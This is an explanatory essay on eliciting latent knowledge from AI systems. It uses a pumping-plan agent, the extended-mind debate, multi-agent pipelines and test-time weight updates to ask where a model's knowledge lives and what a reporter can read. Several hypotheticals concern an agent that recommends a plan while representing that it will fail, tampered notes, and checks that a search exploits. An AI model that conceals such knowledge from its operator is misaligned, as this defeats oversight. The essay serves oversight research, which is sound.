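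Even with these controls, the engineer's questions may have led the model to represent the failure of this seal for the first time, although it had already stored both facts about A and B. She can still use the warning because she gets it before she approves the plan and can check the facts behind it. An investigator who wants to know whether the model hid the danger can't rely on the prompted run and would have to read the activations from the run that produced the original forecast.

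## An agent with notes, retrieved documents and tools

In the seal example, the model's weights held both facts it needed, but an agent often has to collect its facts from several places. An agent is a language model that a program runs repeatedly so that it can search for documents, use other software and keep notes between sessions. The program adds each search result, tool result or note to the context, which the model reads on later forward passes. If a plan is going to fail, the weights may hold part of the reason, a document another part and an old note the rest. It is then unclear whose knowledge a reporter should report.

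### Four facts about a pump

Suppose a water company uses an agent to plan its pumping, and an operator approves the plans. Tonight the agent proposes to run the main pump at site 4 at 90 litres a second for 12 hours. Four facts bear on this plan:

- The agent's weights hold that a pump model called the K7 overheats above 80 litres a second.
- A document in the company's files lists the main pump at site 4 as a K7.
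- A simulator calculates that a K7 running at 90 litres a second will fail after five hours.
- A note from an earlier session records that the backup pump at site 4 is off.

Together, these facts mean that site 4 will stop pumping after five hours. Suppose the agent starts with the request and then finds the document, runs the simulator and opens the note.

| Latest addition to the context | What the model can now work out | What it still lacks |
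|---|---|---|
| The request | Nothing about this pump | The pump's model, its time to failure, the state of the backup |
| The document | The main pump will overheat | Its time to failure, the state of the backup |
| The simulator's result | The main pump will stop after five hours | The state of the backup |
| The note | The backup won't take over, so the plan will fail | Nothing |

Until the note is in the context, no forward pass can represent that the plan will fail for these reasons. If the agent had opened the note first, the simulator's result would have been the last piece of information it needed. The fact in the weights, that K7s overheat, matters mainly at the start, because without it the agent might never have run the simulator. Once the simulator has returned its result, the agent no longer needs that fact.

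The model may never run a forward pass whose activations represent the failure. Even with all the facts in its context, it may not combine them, just as it may not combine facts stored in its weights. Or the agent may stop after running the simulator because it assumes that the backup will take over. In either case, an honest reporter reading the activations from any of these passes would answer that the plan will work, even though the note is in a file that anyone at the company could open.

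### Two smaller ELK problems

An appendix to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers a predictor with a "cognitive scratchspace", such as pen and paper or an external calculating device. The predictor uses its inner model of the world to choose the scratchspace steps that should lead to the best forecast. For the water company's agent, the inner model would be what the language model has learned about pumps, and the scratchspace would include the simulator.

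Latent knowledge can then arise in at least two places: the inner model and whatever algorithm the predictor runs on the scratchspace. Christiano and colleagues conclude that this turns one large ELK problem into two smaller ones. The difficulty of the second depends on the algorithm. If the simulator applies a published formula for wear, an engineer can read every line of it. But if the simulator is a neural network trained on maintenance records, it might represent that the pump will burst and flood the control room, yet output only "5 hours". The simulator would then need its own reporter, because the language model receives only the number.

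Christiano and colleagues sketch three ways to get honest answers from the inner model, and think the same ideas could apply to the scratchspace:

- Developers could use imitative generalization to learn the inner model in a form that people can use, and then apply ELK to it directly.
- They could require each answer to come with a certificate, meaning some evidence that the answer is good. For example, it might show that the answer came from the fastest function that does well on the training questions.
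- They could train the whole system on the ELK objective and hope that it learns to use its inner model honestly.

Christiano and colleagues are sceptical of the last option. A powerful model probably knows whether an input could have appeared in training, and its answers might go wrong on inputs that couldn't have. They also expect a realistic system to contain a messy collection of inner models. In an extreme case, the predictor might design a new kind of AI and run it on the scratchspace, and the predictor would then face its own alignment problem. They would leave that problem to future people and AI systems, as long as the predictor is motivated to solve it.

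Two honest reporters still might not produce a warning. Before the agent opens the note, the operator could ask both whether site 4 will pump all night. The simulator covers only the main pump, so its reporter can say only that this pump will stop after five hours. The language model's reporter answers yes, because the model predicts that the backup will take over. In the appendix, the predictor's own reasoning is supposed to use the inner model's knowledge to answer questions, but here the agent would first have to read the note.

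### When the context and the weights disagree

The sources may also contradict one another. Suppose the document gives the K7's limit as 100 litres a second, while the figure in the weights is 80. The model might recall 80 and read 100, so both could appear in its activations. A reporter that finds "the limit is 80" has found something the model represents, but the forecast may use the document's figure instead. The operator needs to know which figure the forecast relies on. Researchers could test this by altering one of the two representations and seeing whether the forecast changes, as they did with the discs in Othello-GPT.

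The context can also conflict with a habit from training. In the gender bias test by Feng and colleagues, the model's activations preserved the content of the text better than its answers did. A reporter can have such habits too. LatentQA, for example, described people based on associations with their names. Similarly, a reporter that has learned that backup pumps are normally on might report that this one is on, even if the model has read the note and represents the pump as off.

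Sometimes a source was once correct but is now out of date. The maker may have improved the K7 since the model's training ended, and someone may have switched the backup on since the agent wrote its note. Suppose the note is a week old, and that each day there was a 10% chance that someone switched the backup on and left it on. The probability that it is still off is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

The honest answer under Friedl and colleagues' definition would be the agent's best guess, that the backup is on and the plan will work. The operator would probably not approve a plan with a 48% chance of failure, so the dated note is more useful to her than the honest answer. She could also send someone to look at the pump.

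### Otto's notebook

If the agent never opens its note, does it know that the backup is off? In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers discuss a similar question about people. They compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes there too.

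Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, since the belief was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for Inga. They reject the alternative that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, because it adds a step to every explanation of what he does. They consider that step as pointless as explaining Inga's actions by her beliefs about her memory.

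They also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, so he walks there instead. The only difference between the two men is in their notebooks, so if they have different beliefs, the beliefs can't be entirely in their heads.

Suppose two agents have the same weights and the same request, but one has a note saying the backup is off and the other has a note saying it is on. Until they open their notes, their activations are the same, apart from any randomness in the computation. If Clark and Chalmers are right about such cases, the two agents may already have different beliefs, and no ELK reporter that reads only activations could tell them apart.

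Clark and Chalmers count only some available texts as beliefs. They list four features of Otto's case and are unsure whether the fourth is necessary. The table applies these features to an agent.

| Feature of Otto's notebook | The agent's own notes | A document found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Yes, if the program loads the notes into every session, but less clearly if the agent has to decide to look | Usually no |
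| The information is easy to get | Yes | Yes, if the search finds it |
| He accepts the information automatically | Probably, unless the agent checks its notes | It depends on how far the agent trusts the source |
| He consciously endorsed the information in the past | Unclear | No |

How the program loads the agent's memory can therefore make a large difference. If it puts the whole memory file into the context at the start of each session, the note about the backup reaches the activations and is a good candidate for a belief. If the agent has to search an archive instead, the note is less like a belief and less likely to affect the plan. The hard case for a reporter is a note that the agent nearly always consults but does not consult tonight.

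Automatic acceptance makes a note more like a belief, but it also makes the agent easier to mislead. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe information that someone had slipped into his notebook, but don't offer a general answer. If an intruder changed the agent's note to "backup on", the agent would accept it and approve the plan, and an honest reporter would repeat the false entry. A cautious developer would have the agent check who wrote a note and when, though this would make its notes less like Otto's.

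The simulator raises a different question, because it supplies a calculation. The philosopher Brie Gertler points out that Clark and Chalmers argue separately for processing outside the brain and, more contentiously, for beliefs outside the brain. Their example of outside processing is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes together. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in the head but about 300 milliseconds with a button, including the time to choose the button. Players rotate shapes with the button partly to find out whether they will fit, and Clark and Chalmers count this rotation as part of thinking. On that view, the simulator's calculation could be part of the agent's thinking even though the language model never represents its steps.

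### Objections to the extended mind

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that Clark and Chalmers infer from something's close interaction with a thinker that it is part of the thinker's mind. Nerve cells, for example, trigger the contraction of a muscle but are not part of the muscle. Adams and Aizawa call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. On this view, the note remains something the agent consults, however often the agent uses it and however much the agent trusts it.

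Adams and Aizawa think that whether something counts as thinking depends on the kind of process it is. They propose that thinking must involve content whose meaning doesn't come from social convention. The word "off" means what it does because English speakers use it that way, but people can't decide by agreement what a group of brain cells represents. They add that the brain processes information differently from notebooks and electronic devices, so a science covering all of them would probably find few interesting laws.

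It is unclear how their test applies to a language model. They think brain states don't get their meaning by convention, partly because people can't pick out a particular brain state and assign a meaning to it. Researchers can pick out an activation in a network and change it, but nobody assigned the meaning "mine" to a direction in Othello-GPT. Training produced that direction, and the researchers had to discover what it represented. This suggests at least one relevant difference between activations and a written note, whether or not activations count as thoughts.

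Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, objects that the evidence for extended cognition is compatible with a less radical hypothesis, that thinking depends heavily on things in the environment but doesn't include them. For example, someone looking for his best friend in a room where she is the only other person can just look for signs of life, without forming a detailed mental picture of everything there. The room makes his task easier but isn't part of his mind. Similarly, a historian needs to know about the German economy in the 1920s to understand the invasion of Poland, but the economy was not part of the invasion. If both hypotheses explain the evidence equally well, Rupert prefers the less radical one.

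Piredda's *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2017) defends the extended mind against Adams and Aizawa. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the coupling-constitution fallacy, but say that thinking is spread over a system only if the whole system takes responsibility for what its representations mean. One way to apply this condition to the agent is to consider a note that contradicts the site's control panel. A system that detects the conflict and corrects the note comes closer to meeting the condition than one that merely stores both.

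The operator can read the note without settling this dispute, and she has a reason to read it even on Rupert's view, because the agent's behaviour depends on it. The dispute matters more to an investigator asking whether the agent withheld something it knew. If the unopened note counts as a belief, the agent gave the operator a plan that it believed would fail, or at least had the information to see would fail, whereas if the note is only a tool, the agent was careless not to open it.

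### Model, instance or thread

The investigator also has to decide which agent wrote the note. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers asks what a person is talking to in a conversation with a chatbot. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, sets out the four candidates he considers:

- The model itself is a set of numbers, which compute nothing until hardware runs them.
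- A hardware instance is a particular set of machines running the model. It may serve many conversations at once, and a conversation may move to other machines.
- A virtual instance is a running copy of the model that different machines carry out at different times. But a company can switch to another model during a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.
- A thread is a series of such runs, each of which receives the history of the conversation from the one before.

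Chalmers chooses the thread. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a post about his argument, compares a virtual instance to a shopping cart on Amazon. Computers around the world may store the cart, but the customer has one cart and can rely on finding the same items in it. In an article on why chatbots may not be coherent persons, the research organisation Rethink Priorities says that different processors may handle successive rounds of one conversation and recompute its history each time.

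Chalmers defines a thread by the passing on of conversational history. Tonight's session didn't receive the earlier conversation, so it may be a different thread from the session that wrote the note. If so, the agent that reads the note isn't the agent that endorsed it, and the note is more like a message from a colleague than an entry in Otto's notebook. The memory file might carry over enough to join the two sessions into one thread, but a single sentence about a backup pump is a borderline case at best.

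Congdon doubts that threads last even through one conversation. He expects that text would still make sense if a program alternated between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet with every token, though he hasn't tried it. He suggests that if threads exist at all, each one lasts for a single token, which comes from the preceding context and the weights that processed it. The knowledge would then belong to something very close to a single forward pass.

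Chalmers avoids claiming that chatbots have real beliefs. He says a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that belief. He acknowledges that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the apartment. Congdon objects that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a chatbot's quasi-beliefs, which makes them look more like predictions about a character.

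Quasi-beliefs are a problem for ELK because they depend on behaviour. An agent may have worked out that the plan will fail, but still recommend it and answer every question as if it will work. Its behaviour may be hard to distinguish from that of an agent that expects the plan to work. Reading activations is meant to tell these two agents apart. Chalmers's account can help identify which runs and which stretch of history belong to one interlocutor, but a reporter has to determine what those runs represent.

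### Results that no single agent has

Companies also divide work among several agents. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (2024) describes a design with two. The Reasoner forms beliefs and stores them in a memory, and the Talker uses them to converse with the user. The Talker draws its next reply, u, from the distribution

Talker(u | c, I(b); Φ),

where c is the context, I(b) is a set of instructions that takes account of the latest stored belief b, and Φ is the Talker's weights. The formula includes the Reasoner's conclusion, but not the activations that led to it.

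Suppose the Reasoner stores "site 4 will pump until 5 a.m." A reporter reading the Talker's activations could find that belief, but perhaps not the reason for it. If the Reasoner had also represented that the main pump would burst, but had not stored this, the Talker could honestly answer that it knew of no danger. The operator would need a reporter that reads the Reasoner's activations. If nobody saved them, she could recreate them by running the same weights on the same context, provided the program had kept both.

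The important conclusion may also never form in any agent. Suppose one agent finds the document, runs the simulator and reports, "Main pump may stop early. Backup should cover it." Another reads the notes and reports, "No changes at site 4 this week," which is true because the backup was already off. A third receives only these two summaries and approves the plan. Only the first agent's context contained the five-hour limit, and only the second's contained the state of the backup, so even a perfect reporter on each agent would find no representation of the plan failing.

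Some researchers attribute knowledge to groups. Rupert discusses the work of Edwin Hutchins, who studied how a team navigates a large ship. Hutchins argued that a group as a whole can remember, perceive or hold a hypothesis, often when no individual member does. Rupert doesn't rule this out, but thinks that cases involving one person are a safer test of whether minds extend beyond the body.

Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's beliefs may be partly in another person's head if there is enough trust, reliance and access. They cite a newspaper report that the basketball coach John Wooden rarely remembered names and relied on his wife Nell's excellent memory for them. An agent that always asks a records agent before acting might have a similar relationship with it. The agent that approved the pumping plan had no such relationship, because it relied on a summary and never asked about the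 backup.

A group of agents can also reach a conclusion that none of its language models represents. Suppose the company adds a rule to the program that coordinates the agents. The program now sets `reject` to 1 if one agent reports that the main pump will fail before the end of the plan and another reports that the backup is off. This variable tracks whether plans fail for this reason, and it improves the system's choices. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* includes both among its informal signs of knowledge. The operator can read the variable directly, but a reporter that examined only the models' activations would miss it.

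### Who owns the warning?

An outside search makes it even harder to assign ownership. Suppose a program generates 200 pumping schedules. The agent checks each schedule in a separate session, with the document and the simulator but without the note. The program then runs the cheapest schedule that passes. Twenty of the schedules need the backup at site 4, and all 20 would fail if run. If the program chose at random, it would pick one of these 10% of the time. But relying on the backup saves the cost of opening another site, so these 20 are the cheapest, and the program picks one every time.

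On one view, the knowledge belongs to the forward pass that selects the action, so a reporter would have to read the activations from that pass. This suits an investigator who wants to know whether the agent recommended a plan while representing that it would fail, but it gives the operator no warning if the agent hasn't opened the note. In the outside search, an ordinary program compares the costs, so no forward pass selects the plan. The closest substitute is the pass in which the agent approved the winning schedule. Its activations contain nothing about the other 199 schedules or why this one won, and an honest reporter would answer that the schedule will work.

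If the knowledge belongs to the whole system, the reporter has to cover much more: the weights, the activations from every session, the notes and documents, the simulator's internal state and the search program's records. This material contains all four facts about the pump, but a system can contain every fact needed for a conclusion without having reached it. The search would have picked the same schedule whether the backup was on or off, so by the informal signs in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, even the whole system doesn't know that the plan will fail. Reading everything could still reveal that the search favours schedules that depend on site 4, and the operator would then know where to look.

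It is also unclear where the whole system ends. Clark and Chalmers think their conditions for belief would usually rule out a person's beliefs being spread across the internet. An agent that can search the internet has access to an enormous number of facts it has never looked up. If a reporter had to include everything that follows from them, an honest answer would require more research than the agent had done.

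The operator can also do without an owner. She has a program collect whatever is relevant to her question, "Will site 4 keep pumping until morning?", including the notes, and put it into the context of a new run. The reporter then reads the activations from that run. The model has a good chance of representing the failure there, so the operator can get a warning even if no earlier pass contained one. As with the engineer's questions about the seal, the new run may have created the conclusion, so it is poor evidence that the original agent concealed anything.

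This method depends on collecting the right material, and the outside search exploits any gaps. Suppose the company runs the new check on all 200 schedules before the program chooses, and the check catches 18 of the 20 that will fail. It misses the other two because they use an entrance to the archive's old site map, where the notes list the same backup under a different number. Although the check has caught 90% of the failures, the program picks one of the two it missed because they are still the cheapest schedules on the list.

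## A model that changes its own weights while it runs

The water company's agent kept new information in notes, and its weights did not change after training. Some newer models change part of their own weights while they read, and other systems turn a document into extra weights in less than a second. Weights can then hold a fact about tonight, so a reporter that reads only the activations may miss it.

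### A matrix that fits both descriptions

Linear attention is a simplified form of attention that keeps what it has read in a single matrix, S. For each item, the layer computes a key k, which it uses to find the item later, and a value v, which holds the content. It then adds their outer product to the matrix:

S ← S + vkᵀ

To retrieve an item, it multiplies S by a query vector.

Suppose the SmartVault's predictor reads that the camera is covered and the door is locked. The key for the camera is (1, 0) and the value for "covered" is (2, 1). The key for the door is (0, 1) and the value for "locked" is (0, 3). With a semicolon between rows, the two outer products are [2 0; 1 0] and [0 0; 0 3], so

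S = [2 0; 1 3].

Multiplying S by the camera's key gives the first column, (2, 1), which means "covered". Retrieval is exact here because the keys are perpendicular. If the door's key were (0.6, 0.8), S would be [2 0; 2.8 2.4] and the camera's key would return (2, 2.8), which is "covered" with some of "locked" mixed in.

S depends on tonight's input, as activations do, and it multiplies later vectors, as weights do. Researchers call such a matrix "fast weights". The matrices that produce the keys, values and queries are the "slow weights", and they stay the same for every input after training. For someone approving a plan, S is part of the latent state because it records that the camera is covered tonight. But a reporter can't interpret the four numbers in S unless it has learned which key the slow weights assign to the camera.

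### Training on the text while reading it

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replaced the matrix with a small model and the addition with a step of training. In their test-time training layers, the small model's weights W change with every token:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

This is one step of gradient descent. Here xₜ is the vector for the current token, ℓ is a loss that measures how badly the small model predicts the token's value from its key, ∇ℓ is the gradient of that loss, and η sets the size of the step.

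The addition in the vault example was a training step of this kind. If the small model is a matrix that starts at zero, the gradient for one item is −2vkᵀ, so a step with η = ½ adds vkᵀ. Sun and colleagues prove that a layer that computes every gradient at the starting weights gives the same outputs as linear attention. A layer that uses the current weights corrects for what it has already stored. With the overlapping keys above, it returns exactly (0, 3) for the door, the latest item, but (1.28, 2.44) for the camera.

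Sun and colleagues write that W is "merely a hidden state, not a parameter" from the point of view of training the whole network, which adjusts the slow weights. However, they found training much more stable when the network also learned the starting value W₀, which all texts share. W therefore holds general knowledge before the first token and a mixture of that knowledge and information from the current text afterwards. In models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, the simpler version of the layer kept improving its predictions as the text grew to 32,000 tokens, while Mamba, a rival design with a fixed-size memory, stopped improving after 16,000. *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (2025) applies the same kind of layer to video.

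*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on its input by next-token prediction, updating its ordinary MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) instead of a special layer. MLPs are the kind of layer that supplied "basketball" in the Michael Jordan example. The model takes about one training step per 1,000 tokens, or about 128 steps for the longest texts used. Its attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens, so it relies on the updated weights for anything earlier.

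Tandon and colleagues change the MLPs only in the last quarter of the model's blocks to limit computation, although changing more would help with long texts. To protect what the model learned in its original training, they give each of those blocks a second MLP that stays fixed. The MLPs that change also start from trained weights, so they hold general knowledge as well as case-specific knowledge. Subtracting their starting weights from their current ones (Wₜ − W₀) would isolate what the text added, much as comparing a fine-tuned model with its original isolates the effect of fine-tuning.

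### Context rewritten as a weight change

Even an ordinary model with fixed weights behaves as if its context had changed them. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider one block of a language model, where an attention layer passes its output to an MLP whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention output for a query token alone, and a′ the output for the same token when the model also has the context. The MLP receives Wa′. It would receive the same thing without the context if its weights were W + ΔW, where

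ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

For example, suppose W leaves every vector unchanged, a is (1, 0) and a′ is (1, 2). Then ΔW is [0 0; 2 0], and W + ΔW turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), as the context did.

The equivalence is exact only when the vector a isn't zero and each query token has its own ΔW. In the example, a token whose attention output is (0, 1) would pass through the altered matrix unchanged, whatever the context would have done to it. Most real models also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. These require a second change, to a vector that the block adds to its output, and a model with many blocks needs both changes in every block. Many other matrices would also work. The formula gives the smallest one, and the model never calculates any of them.

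The formula also holds for a network with random weights, because a rank-1 change can make a weight matrix map any non-zero vector to any other, so it is not evidence that a model has learned anything from its context. Dherin and colleagues found better evidence in networks trained on linear regression, where the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from actual fine-tuning. In a single-block network on the same simple task, they also fitted one fixed weight change to as many as 100 queries at once, and the results for new queries approached those of the network with the context. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the formula to other token positions and later blocks, but leaves models trained on language to future work.

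This rewriting doesn't help a reporter, because computing ΔW requires first computing a′, which is an activation from the run with the context.

### Documents turned into weights

Other systems do change their weights while they run. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. A frozen language model reads a document, and the hypernetwork turns the activations from every layer into a low-rank adapter. The hypernetwork is trained to produce adapters that make the model answer without the document as it would have answered with it.

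In one test, they hid a sentence such as "The special magic number is 0042" in a long text, then removed the text and asked for the number. The model, Gemma 2 2B, can normally read at most 8,000 tokens. With the adapter, it gave the right number almost every time for texts of up to 40,000 tokens, although the hypernetwork had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens. On SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions, another version reached 82.5% of the score the model gets when the passage is in its context. Making an adapter took less than a second.

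The number 0042 is specific to one case, but after the conversion it is in the weights, and it stays there across questions until someone removes the adapter. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a similar hypernetwork for very large models. Most of the hypernetwork's parameters carry over from one model to the next. In *vSFT* (2026), an agent updates its weights during use in response to a supervisor's written feedback, so a comment on one plan could affect how the agent handles the next.

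Readers built for fine-tuned models may not work on these adapters. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Merger* that adapters generated for different documents resemble one another much more than fine-tuned adapters do, and concentrate their effect in fewer directions. They merge several adapters into one because storing one for every document can take too much room when documents keep arriving. An auditor who found a false statement in the merged adapter might not be able to tell which document it came from.

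Some designs are meant to make what a model learns last longer. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) adds a phase that moves experience from the context into longer-lasting parameters. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) has a model edit its weights directly and tests whether the model can repair a damaged copy of itself. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that the division between training and use is becoming "a continuum of update timescales".

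*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) starts from that continuum and ranks the parts of a model by how often each one updates. An ordinary language model has only the two extremes, because its attention responds to every token and its MLPs never change after training. The paper's own model, Hope, has a chain of MLPs that update at different intervals. The fast ones adapt quickly but soon forget, while the slow ones keep what they learn for longer. On this view, test-time training is a form of learning from context, because what the model learns disappears with the context.

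### A new inner model for every plan

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* anticipated a harder version of the problem in 2021 and called it "learned learning". Suppose the SmartVault's predictor infers that tonight's plan involves a drone, a net and a magnet. To forecast quickly how these objects will interact, it trains and runs a small model of them. That small model may represent that the drone will carry off the diamond, while the rest of the predictor receives only what it needs to forecast the video.

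A reporter fixed in advance can't read the inner model, because the inner model's variables didn't exist when the reporter was trained, and the inner model for another input may arrange them differently. If the keys in the vault example were swapped, so that the camera's was (0, 1) and the door's was (1, 0), the matrix S would be [0 2; 3 1]. A reporter that still looked up the camera with (1, 0) would get (0, 3) and report that the camera was "locked". Linear attention avoids this because its slow weights assign keys in the same way for every input. A predictor that designs its own inner model may not keep the arrangement fixed, so each input needs a new inner reporter.

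The compute for this may be manageable, since the predictor already solves a learning problem for every input. If training a reporter takes little compute compared with training a predictor, the inner reporter adds little too. But people can't label a new set of answers for every plan, so the outer reporter would have to use what it has learned about people instead of their labels.

Christiano and colleagues worry more about what they call the meta-human-simulator, an outer reporter that uses gradient descent to train an inner reporter to answer as a person would. Developers would choose an ELK method over plain gradient descent because they want true answers. Training doesn't push the outer reporter to do the same, because an inner reporter that answers as a person would achieves an equally low loss.

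They consider the same three responses as for the scratchspace. With imitative generalization, the search would find a description of where the inner learner is, and people would use that description during training to apply ELK to the inner learner themselves. The outer reporter would learn to do the same from their answers. This depends on the hope that pointing out the inner learner is easier than training a good inner reporter, and on already having an ELK method that works.

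If developers ask for a certificate instead, it would probably have to combine evidence from training both the outer and inner reporters. Christiano and colleagues call this plausible but see "huge questions and uncertainties".

The last option is to do nothing and hope that whatever makes the outer reporter honest also works on the inner one. For example, developers might reward a reporter for relying on the earliest steps of the predictor's computation, and this might also lead the inner reporter to rely on the earliest steps of the inner model. Christiano and colleagues doubt this would happen, because finding the inner reporter takes far more computation than using it to answer a question, so a penalty on the final answer may have little effect on the search.

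They had very little idea how hard such cases would be. Learned optimization, the broader category that includes learned learning, might either become straightforward once someone solved the problem of mismatched concepts or contain most of the difficulty.

### Where a number is or how long it lasts

One way to draw the line between weights and activations is by where a number is stored. The other is by how long it stays fixed, and for which cases. They sort these systems differently:

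| Numbers | Where they are | How long they stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices that produce keys and values | Weights | Until someone retrains the model |
| S in linear attention | The layer's running state | One token |
| MLPs that Tandon and colleagues update | Weights | About 1,000 tokens |
| Adapter made from a document | Weights | Until someone removes or replaces it |
| ΔW in Dherin and colleagues' formula | Nowhere, since the model never computes it | One token |

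The designer of a reporter needs the second distinction because the reporter's own weights encode what the predictor's numbers mean. Those weights can depend only on what stays the same between the reporter's training and its use. The reporter must receive anything that changes from one plan to the next as input, even if engineers call it a weight.

Leaving out such numbers could lead the owner to lose the diamond. Suppose the predictor queries S only about the door, so the layer outputs (0, 3) and nothing about the camera reaches the later layers. A reporter that reads only the vectors passing between layers would miss the covered camera, but one that also receives S could find it. S holds something like a dispositional belief about tonight, which the model has stored but isn't using.

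With a model like Hope, the designer also has to decide which changes are slow enough to ignore. Suppose it has three MLPs, which update every 1,000, 10,000 and 10 million tokens, and it takes 50,000 tokens to evaluate a plan. The first two MLPs will change while the model evaluates the plan, so the reporter needs their current weights. It can usually treat the third as fixed, but someone has to retest the reporter each time the third MLP updates.

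An adapter shows why it matters which cases a set of weights is used for, as well as how long the weights stay fixed. An adapter made from one night's plan may stay fixed through 100 questions, all about that plan. If the program leaves it in place the next day, the model may describe the room as it was the day before, and an honest reporter would repeat the error. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) reports that weight-updating methods that train a model to imitate its own better-informed answers accumulate knowledge stably but struggle to update outdated facts.

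Slow changes cause a different problem. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is "loss of certification", because every benchmark report and safety review refers to one particular set of weights. Tests of a reporter have the same limitation. After each update, developers could rerun the reporter on old cases with known answers. A failure would show that the meaning of some numbers had shifted, but a reporter that passed could still misread whatever the model had learned since.
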